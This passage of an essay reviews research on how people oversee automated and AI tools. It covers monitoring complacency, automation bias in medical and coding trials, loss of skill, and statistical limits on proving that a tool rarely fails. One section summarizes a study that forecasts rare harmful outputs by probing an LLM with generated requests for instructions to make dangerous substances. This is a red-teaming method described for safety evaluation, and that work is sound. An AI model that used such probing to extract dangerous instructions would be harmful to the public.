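People in these search tasks look at every item, but someone who oversees an automated system usually has other work to do and can choose how often to look. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) credits Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) with the first experimental evidence of how well people monitor under these conditions. Non-pilots used a flight simulator with three jobs: keeping the aircraft on target, managing the fuel and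 watching the engine gauges for faults. When they watched the gauges themselves, they caught over 70% of the faults. When an automated system watched the gauges and they only had to catch its failures, while still doing the other two jobs by hand, they caught far fewer. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job.

Gouraud and colleagues conclude, citing Bailey and Scerbo among others, that complacency depends on how people divide their attention. Eye-tracking studies fit this account, showing that people look less often at the raw instruments when automation is on. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that people who miss the automation's failures look least. Moving the automated display to the center of the screen did not help, so the problem is not just where people look. Merritt and colleagues add that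 complacency in the 1993 experiment was worst when the automation's reliability was high and constant, which is also what a buyer would want from an AI tool.

Medical readers save effort in a similar way. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar describes, people who expected a computer to mark suspicious areas after their first look covered less of the image during that look than people without computer help.

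Removing people's other tasks may not be enough outside the laboratory, because their minds wander. In another simulator study in Gouraud and colleagues' review, researchers interrupted pilots during an approach to ask what they were thinking about. When the automation was doing more and needed nothing from them, the pilots thought more about unrelated things instead of using the spare time to plan ahead.

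### When it makes sense to look away

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling all of this complacency, arguing that rarely checking a reliable system can be the best policy. Merritt and colleagues point out that inferring complacency from a missed failure is circular. A fairer test compares how often people check the system with how often they should.

A simple calculation shows how often that might be. Suppose a system develops λ faults per hour on average, each fault does K dollars of damage per hour until someone notices it, and one look costs c. Someone who looks every T hours spends c/T per hour on looking and, because a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, loses λKT/2 per hour to faults. The total is lowest when

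T = √(2c/λK)

If each check costs $5 and an undetected fault costs $1,000 an hour, the best interval between checks is one hour when faults occur once in 100 hours, and ten hours when they occur once in 10,000. With the longer interval, the average fault goes unnoticed for five hours instead of half an hour. Whoever investigates it afterward will probably call the operator negligent, even though the expected loss from faults has fallen from $5 an hour to 50 cents.

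The argument works for faults that persist and do steady damage. It is weaker when the damage is immediate, as when an agent deletes a database, because checking later doesn't help. It also assumes that the operator knows λ, which few people know for a tool they have never seen fail.

Observations of experienced operators support Moray up to a point. On parts of the British rail network, software sets the routes for trains and signalers step in when they disagree with it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signalers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds. The signalers spent 48% of their time purely on monitoring (individuals ranged from 16% to 73%) and 22% on things unrelated to signaling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. No one sat at the desk for as long as five minutes without attending to the trains. More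 than half of the monitoring was relaxed, with the signaler leaning back, but signalers often intervened straight after it, so they must have been absorbing information.

In a questionnaire, signalers who watched a lot expressed no less trust in the software than those who watched little. Those who intervened often trusted it less and felt they understood it less well. With only 19 people, these comparisons could easily have missed a modest difference in trust. The signalers also spent 9% of their time intervening, so they regularly had a reason to look. Users of a tool that needs correcting once a year have no such reason. No serious software failure occurred while Balfe and colleagues were watching, so they could not tell whether the signalers would have caught one.

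### Reviewing a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a programming experiment that shows how many errors people miss even when errors are common. In it, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

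Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer the successful participants spent checking.

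Rarity cannot explain these misses, because four of every six outputs contained a defect. The silent defects were hard to see, and reviewers had only about a 39% chance of catching one, so detection was already poor before any further decline. That low rate also limits how much harm a further decline could add. An agent that made 40% fewer silent errors of the same severity would do slightly less harm than the current one, even if these reviewers stopped looking altogether.

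Dissanayake and colleagues also found a sign that alertness fades quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct output came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a visible failure would keep reviewers alert only briefly, and people reviewing a tool that seldom fails would rarely see one.

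### Losing the skill

People can regain attention in a moment, but a lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer used. The best-known evidence of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. Some clinics now use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

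In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers had performed without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomized, and according to the review, the season, a change in the kinds of patients or an existing trend could also have produced the drop.

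A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first.

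The two results conflict less than it seems. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been before. In Norway the ratio for experienced doctors was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The AI also didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. For beginners the effect might even be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Loss of skill from AI is a plausible risk, but these studies don't establish that it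 is common or how large it is.

### Counting the missed targets

Wolfe and colleagues report the percentage of targets that people miss, but the harm depends on the number missed.

| Trials with a target | Targets per 1,000 trials | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people miss more than quadruples, but there are one-fiftieth as many targets, so people miss about a twelfth as many. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there would be one target per 1,000 trials, and even someone who never noticed anything would miss only that one. This kind of inattention therefore doesn't make rare errors more harmful in total. Each of the 3 misses per 1,000 trials at 1% would have to be more than five times as harmful as each of the 16 at 10% to do the same total damage.

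Other changes, combined with inattention, could outweigh the benefit of a tool that makes fewer errors. Suppose reviewers catch 84% of errors when a tenth of outputs are wrong, as in the middle row, and then lose a fifth of that ability, about the relative drop the Polish study found. They would catch roughly 66% and miss about twice as many errors as before, so the tool's error rate would have to fall by more than half to compensate. If they stopped checking altogether, as the users in the earlier worked example did, the harm would be greater still.

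## How users' trust comes to differ from a tool's reliability

People almost always decide to stop checking a tool by impression rather than by measuring its error probability. They form that impression from their own experience, from what others tell them and from how the output reads. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), the standard account of this process, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust makes people more willing to rely on a tool, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that it isn't the only influence. People also consider how good their own judgment is, how serious a mistake would be and how much time the tool saves.

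Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for every task. Suppose a lawyer uses an LLM equally often to summarize contracts and to find case citations, and believes it is 90% reliable. If the summaries are 99.9% reliable and the citations 80%, the lawyer is about right on average but will check the summaries too much and the citations too little. Besides calibration, Lee and See ask how finely trust varies with capability, and whether people trust a particular function or the system as a whole.

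### Why experience doesn't correct the impression

Lee and See describe a loop in which people who distrust a system don't use it, so they never see it work and go on distrusting it. When errors are silent, too much trust can sustain itself in a similar way. If a tool gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong and users notice 90% of the errors in whatever they check, a user who checks everything will find about nine errors. One who checks a tenth of the outputs will find about one, and may conclude that the tool hardly ever fails. That user should compare the one error with the 100 outputs checked rather than with all 1,000, but few people keep count.

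If errors are rarer still, even people who notice every one can misjudge how often the tool fails. Suppose p is 0.1%, and many people each use the tool 500 times and notice every error. About 61% of them will see no errors, 30% will see one and 9% will see more. Most users therefore have no sign that the tool ever fails, although 500 uses without an error are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Someone who has seen one error has experienced an error rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate. Nobody's experience matches the true rate, so the same tool can leave most of its users too trusting and a minority too suspicious.

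Clear feedback doesn't always help users notice a tool's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. In fact, all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians could have learned this from the results they saw, but they struggled to. The AI's classification may have influenced how they interpreted the evidence against it.

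### Algorithm aversion

People can also lose too much trust in a tool after an error. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than the human alternative. People punish simple algorithmic tools for minor mistakes more harshly than they would punish a human adviser, according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). This can do as much harm as over-reliance. Someone who gives up a tool that errs once in 1,000 times and goes back to doing the job by hand, erring once in 50, will make 20 times as many errors.

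Anthis and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on how errors by generative AI affect people's willingness to use it. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

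So more errors reduced use, but not by much. For risk-neutral participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, the value of each use would have dropped by $0.20, from $0.45 after one failure to $0.25 after five. Participants' bids dropped by only $0.06. This may be partly because they wrote the prompts themselves and so were also betting on their own skill. Still, people who react this weakly to the difference between a 10% and a 50% error rate are unlikely to react properly to the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

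The experiment had no group that saw ten successes, so it can't show how much the first visible error reduces trust. Measuring that drop would be a more relevant test for a tool that almost never fails.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Anthis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between average bids after failures on simple diagrams ($0.23) and after failures on complex ones ($0.25). They had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, which was reasonable because Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, had found that people judge an AI as if the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for it.

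Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether the model would solve it. Participants who predicted its performance nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. When they learned that it had failed a problem, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people.

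This way of thinking persisted despite a good deal of feedback. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of problems, whether easy or hard, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, 55% of participants ended up with that policy and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain black box, 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it everything. Seeing the AI succeed where people fail seems to have convinced some participants that it must be good at easy problems too.

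Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its failures, all of which other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were reasonable misunderstandings. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one. Others were bizarre, like answering the same question with a brand of baby food. Parents' beliefs about the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after bizarre failures than after reasonable ones. Of the parents who had seen bizarre failures, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, roughly 6 and 15 people, so the effect on actual use is less certain.

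Users lose more trust in a tool when they notice an absurd answer, such as advice about baby food for someone buying a car seat, than when they notice a wrong answer that sounds sensible. For severe errors, this reaction is the wrong way round. Nobody will follow the absurd answer, so the sensible-sounding one is more likely to do harm.

People may also confuse how often a tool fails with how serious its failures are. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to rate an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Where those people stood relative to the track influenced the ratings most, although the instructions had explained that the AI could not take danger into account. Considering danger makes sense when estimating pL, the expected harm. But in a short trial, which person the AI misses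 is partly luck, so two tools with the same failure rate p could get very different ratings.

The results from Dreyfuss and Raux and from the diagram experiment may both be right. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI that fails in ways a human wouldn't, as they accept calculators, as long as they can see the pattern in its failures. In their experiment, all the failures came at one end of the difficulty scale, so the pattern was fairly easy to spot. When errors are rare, users seldom see enough of them to find a pattern.

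### Trials of wrong advice

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to give people advice known to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

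The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three of the six cases where it contained errors, the drop on those three was about 28 points. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the physicians viewed them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

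Both groups had an AI, however, so some of the difference arose because good advice helped the control group. The trial doesn't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that this can happen. It describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy below what it was without advice.

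Bad advice from people may also mislead users. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings (2026)* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. At least part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

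In most of these trials the AI is wrong far too often to resemble a tool that rarely fails. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, comes a little closer because it began with a run of successes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to earn a lot of trust, or at least to keep the trust the readers started with. A realistic test would take far longer, because at an error rate of 0.1% each radiologist would have to read about 12,000 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

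AI advice can also fail to help without doing measurable harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. Online participants without special expertise saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the second gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

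Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance, and it is suggestive, since some participants fixed on the first answer even when the second was correct. But a gain too small to be significant is not a loss, and finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect doesn't prove that the two differ. The AI's wrong answers may also have been on questions that the participants couldn't have answered anyway. In the study's wider set of questions, the model got about 31% wrong, and people correctly answered only some of those, amounting to 8.9% of the full set. Even someone who knew exactly when to distrust the model could have corrected fewer than a third of its errors by using these people's answers.

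### When people should have trusted the AI more

Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters did better with a worse AI has become a standard warning against high-quality AI. The worse AI was right about 75% of the time and the better one about 85%, according to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*. The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. By his reading, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, so the difference that made the study famous is one percentage point. Overruling the better AI lowered recruiters' accuracy by more than ten points, since they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

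Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Recruiters learned about their AI's quality only from a short description, whose two versions differed in a few words and a number (for instance, "very well" instead of "well", and 85% instead of 75%). The statistical evidence was also weak. He is more confident in the finding that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, which matters most for the argument about checking.

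Other research supports his broader point. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with an LLM and 74% without it. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

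Collins concludes that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable if every mistake is equally serious, as in the recruiters' task, but it can fail badly if a few mistakes are far more serious than the rest. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer corrects nine of those errors but also spoils 20 correct outputs. Removing the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes from 21 to 10. But if an uncaught error costs $10,000 and a spoiled output costs $100, removing the reviewer increases the total loss from $12,000 to $100,000.

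The reviewer's advantage disappears if wrongly overruling the tool is as harmful as missing an error, as it often is in medicine. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded what clinicians did when an AI disagreed with their first diagnosis of an ear image. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of 499 cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of those. They rejected it in the other 104 cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 31.7%.

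### Experts and lay users

In the ear study, when the AI disagreed with them, junior residents rejected its recommendation about a fifth of the time and otology professors about a third. The residents were right in 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it, and the professors in 11 of 26. Expertise made people more willing to reject the AI's recommendation and better at choosing when to do so, although even the professors were wrong in most of the cases where they rejected it.

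Adam Stein makes the general argument in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also credits three AI tools. Stein writes that experts have their own standard for a good answer, so a physician can usually tell when a recommendation is clinically implausible. A small-business owner who asks an AI about a contract has no such standard, so they have to go by fluency and formatting and may never find out that something went wrong. The essay offers no data, but its argument is consistent with the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which advanced programmers fixed silent defects more than three times as often as beginners.

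Expertise protects users only partly, however. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. They still did better than the least experienced readers. Stein's word "implausible" matters because a radiologist will notice if the AI finds a tumor in an empty corner of the image, but a suggestion that is off by one category looks like something a competent colleague might say.

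The subject of a person's expertise also matters. The physicians in the Pakistani trial knew medicine and had studied AI's weaknesses for 20 hours, but flawed advice still misled them. A user who knows that LLMs make mistakes has reason to be careful in general, but can't tell from that alone which answers are wrong.

Lay users have more to gain than experts from a tool that is usually right, but they are often less able to tell when they shouldn't rely on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

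### Confidence ratings, explanations and citations

Tools could help users by showing how likely each answer is to be right, and people do respond to such ratings. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people without fact-checking expertise to assess eight claims with an AI's help. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say the claim needed more research. They used 62.6% of the verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was lower.

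Relying on the confidence percentage was a mistake in this experiment, because Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certain verdicts were wrong as often as uncertain ones. A confidence rating makes people rely on a tool more selectively, but this helps only if the rating is higher when the tool is more likely to be right.

A more informative rating did help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green-to-red traffic light, which the researchers derived from the judgments of three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the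 rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating. Other models may also find planted errors easier to spot than mistakes they would have made themselves.

Explanations have a weaker record. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used about 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. But fewer people opened all the evidence behind the verdicts when they had an explanation (55% to 57%) than when they did not (83%). According to *AI Consilium (2026)*, a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

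Citations are supposed to work better because users can check them, but users don't always do so. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people clicked on a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where the evidence was on the same screen, 64% of people opened all of it.

But reading the evidence can also mislead people. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an LLM's answer with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw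 no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported the LLM.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing citations, so other differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. The physicians also had reason to be impressed by such citations. Of the questions that three physicians rated, the LLM was right on 92.9% of those where most saw support for its answer and on 65.8% of the others. But about four-fifths of its answers appeared to have support, so these figures imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers did too. A physician who double-checked only the answers without apparent support would avoid most of the work but leave nearly half of the errors unchecked.

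## How rare failures are estimated

If users can't learn from their own experience how often a tool fails, its developer could measure the error probability and publish it. The simplest way is to run the tool on a set of test items and count the errors. With a very reliable tool the count will often be zero, but that doesn't mean the error probability is zero.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose each test item has the same probability p of producing an error, independently of the others. The chance of n correct outputs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

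(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on p | Errors per day at that bound, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A tool that makes no errors on 500 items could still have an error probability of 0.6%. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. A tool that only just met that standard would still make about 100 errors a day if people used it a million times a day.

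A tool whose true failure rate p is far below 1 in 10,000 can easily fail a test meant to show that p is below that level. One error in n trials raises the upper bound on p to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. To have a 95% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error, a tool needs a p of about 1 in 600,000, nearly sixty times lower than the claimed 1 in 10,000.

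Graders may also miss errors. If they notice only a share q of them, a test with no reported errors limits pq rather than p, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(qn). In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. If graders caught errors at that rate, 500 outputs without a reported error would show only that p is below about 1.5%. Answer keys contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Even if only 1% of a test's answers are wrong, a tool with a p of 0.1% and a perfect tool will get almost the same score.

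### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers of aircraft and industrial control systems ran into these limits long before LLMs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

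Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the real system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. Many AI tools are closer to this case than to a flight computer, since a developer can generate thousands of outputs at once. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. If each check costs $90, as in the earlier example, 30,000 checks cost $2.7 million.

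In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, they derived

chance of t more hours without a failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given number of hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. The same reasoning applies to uses. After 30,000 trials without an error, the chance of at least one error in the next 30,000 uses is 50%. At a million uses a day, customers reach that number in about 43 minutes.

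Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's good record with similar products adds only limited evidence to the test results. If a method has produced n successes in n projects and there is no other evidence about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the expected chance of failure is still 1 in 12, even assuming the next project is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

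Fixing the errors that testing reveals brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. An update to an LLM may likewise change its behavior on tasks nobody meant to alter, so a clean record for the old version is only weak evidence about the new one.

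Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this reliability came from years of operating many copies, not from tests before release.

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, concluded that proving such cars safe by test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, with miles as the trials.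 A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Cars twice as safe as the benchmark would still have a 78% chance of at least one death along the way, so they would probably fail the test.

Office tools rarely need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If a pharmacy can accept one dangerous error in 100,000 outputs, 300,000 trials without such an error are enough. Testing on that scale is affordable if a computer can grade the outputs, but very expensive if a pharmacist has to.

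### When test conditions differ from use

All of these calculations assume that the test items resemble what users will ask. Suppose a tool gets 0.01% of easy requests and 2% of hard ones wrong. If 1% of the test items are hard, it will fail on about 0.03% of the test. If 10% of real requests are hard, it will fail on about 0.21% of them, seven times the test rate. A longer test with the same share of hard items would only estimate the 0.03% more precisely. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

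Testers can instead concentrate on the cases where they expect failures. Such stress tests find errors faster, but their results are hard to convert into an error probability. A beam that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. Software has no comparable scale of stress, so Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress testing as at best an aid to finding faults. LLMs have the same problem. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT can fail problems that people find easy after solving ones they find hard.

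A stress test can still support a limited claim if the testers know how common the hard cases are. If some type of request makes up 1% of use and the tool handles 500 of them without an error, errors on that type affect at most 0.6% × 1% = 0.006% of all outputs. The error rate on the other 99% of requests has to be estimated separately.

Some testers use software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others that will occur.

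### Extrapolating from small tests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. An LLM's answers vary, so a query that it answers safely today may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of answers to it that show some unwanted behavior. A thousand queries may all produce safe answers when tried once and still differ greatly in this probability, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest.

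The method fits a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

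Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts of rare failures on large numbers of generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 72% of the time over a wider range of test sizes. But the average error over that wider range was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. About a third were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

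Most of these experiments measured how likely the model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, and counted how many contained useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

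Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and they drew both sets of queries from the same source. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate a thousand times further. The researchers expect the method to work at that scale, but their experiments didn't go that far. They also didn't test what happens when users change their behavior, as people who want dangerous instructions will.

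The main difficulty with everyday errors is recognizing them. The method requires hundreds of answers to some queries, and a program has to classify each answer as good or bad. A program can check whether a cited court case exists, but it may not be able to tell whether a diagnosis is subtly wrong.

### Estimating the probability of a single output

Researchers can also estimate very small probabilities from what they know about a model's inner workings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often three very small language models would choose a particular word or word fragment as their next output. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence by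 chance.

One approach, importance sampling, favors inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for oversampling them. If an input is 1,000 times as likely to appear in the altered sample as in the original one, each rare output it causes counts as only a thousandth of one. This gives the right answer on average, but it fails if the sampling never finds an input that triggers the output.

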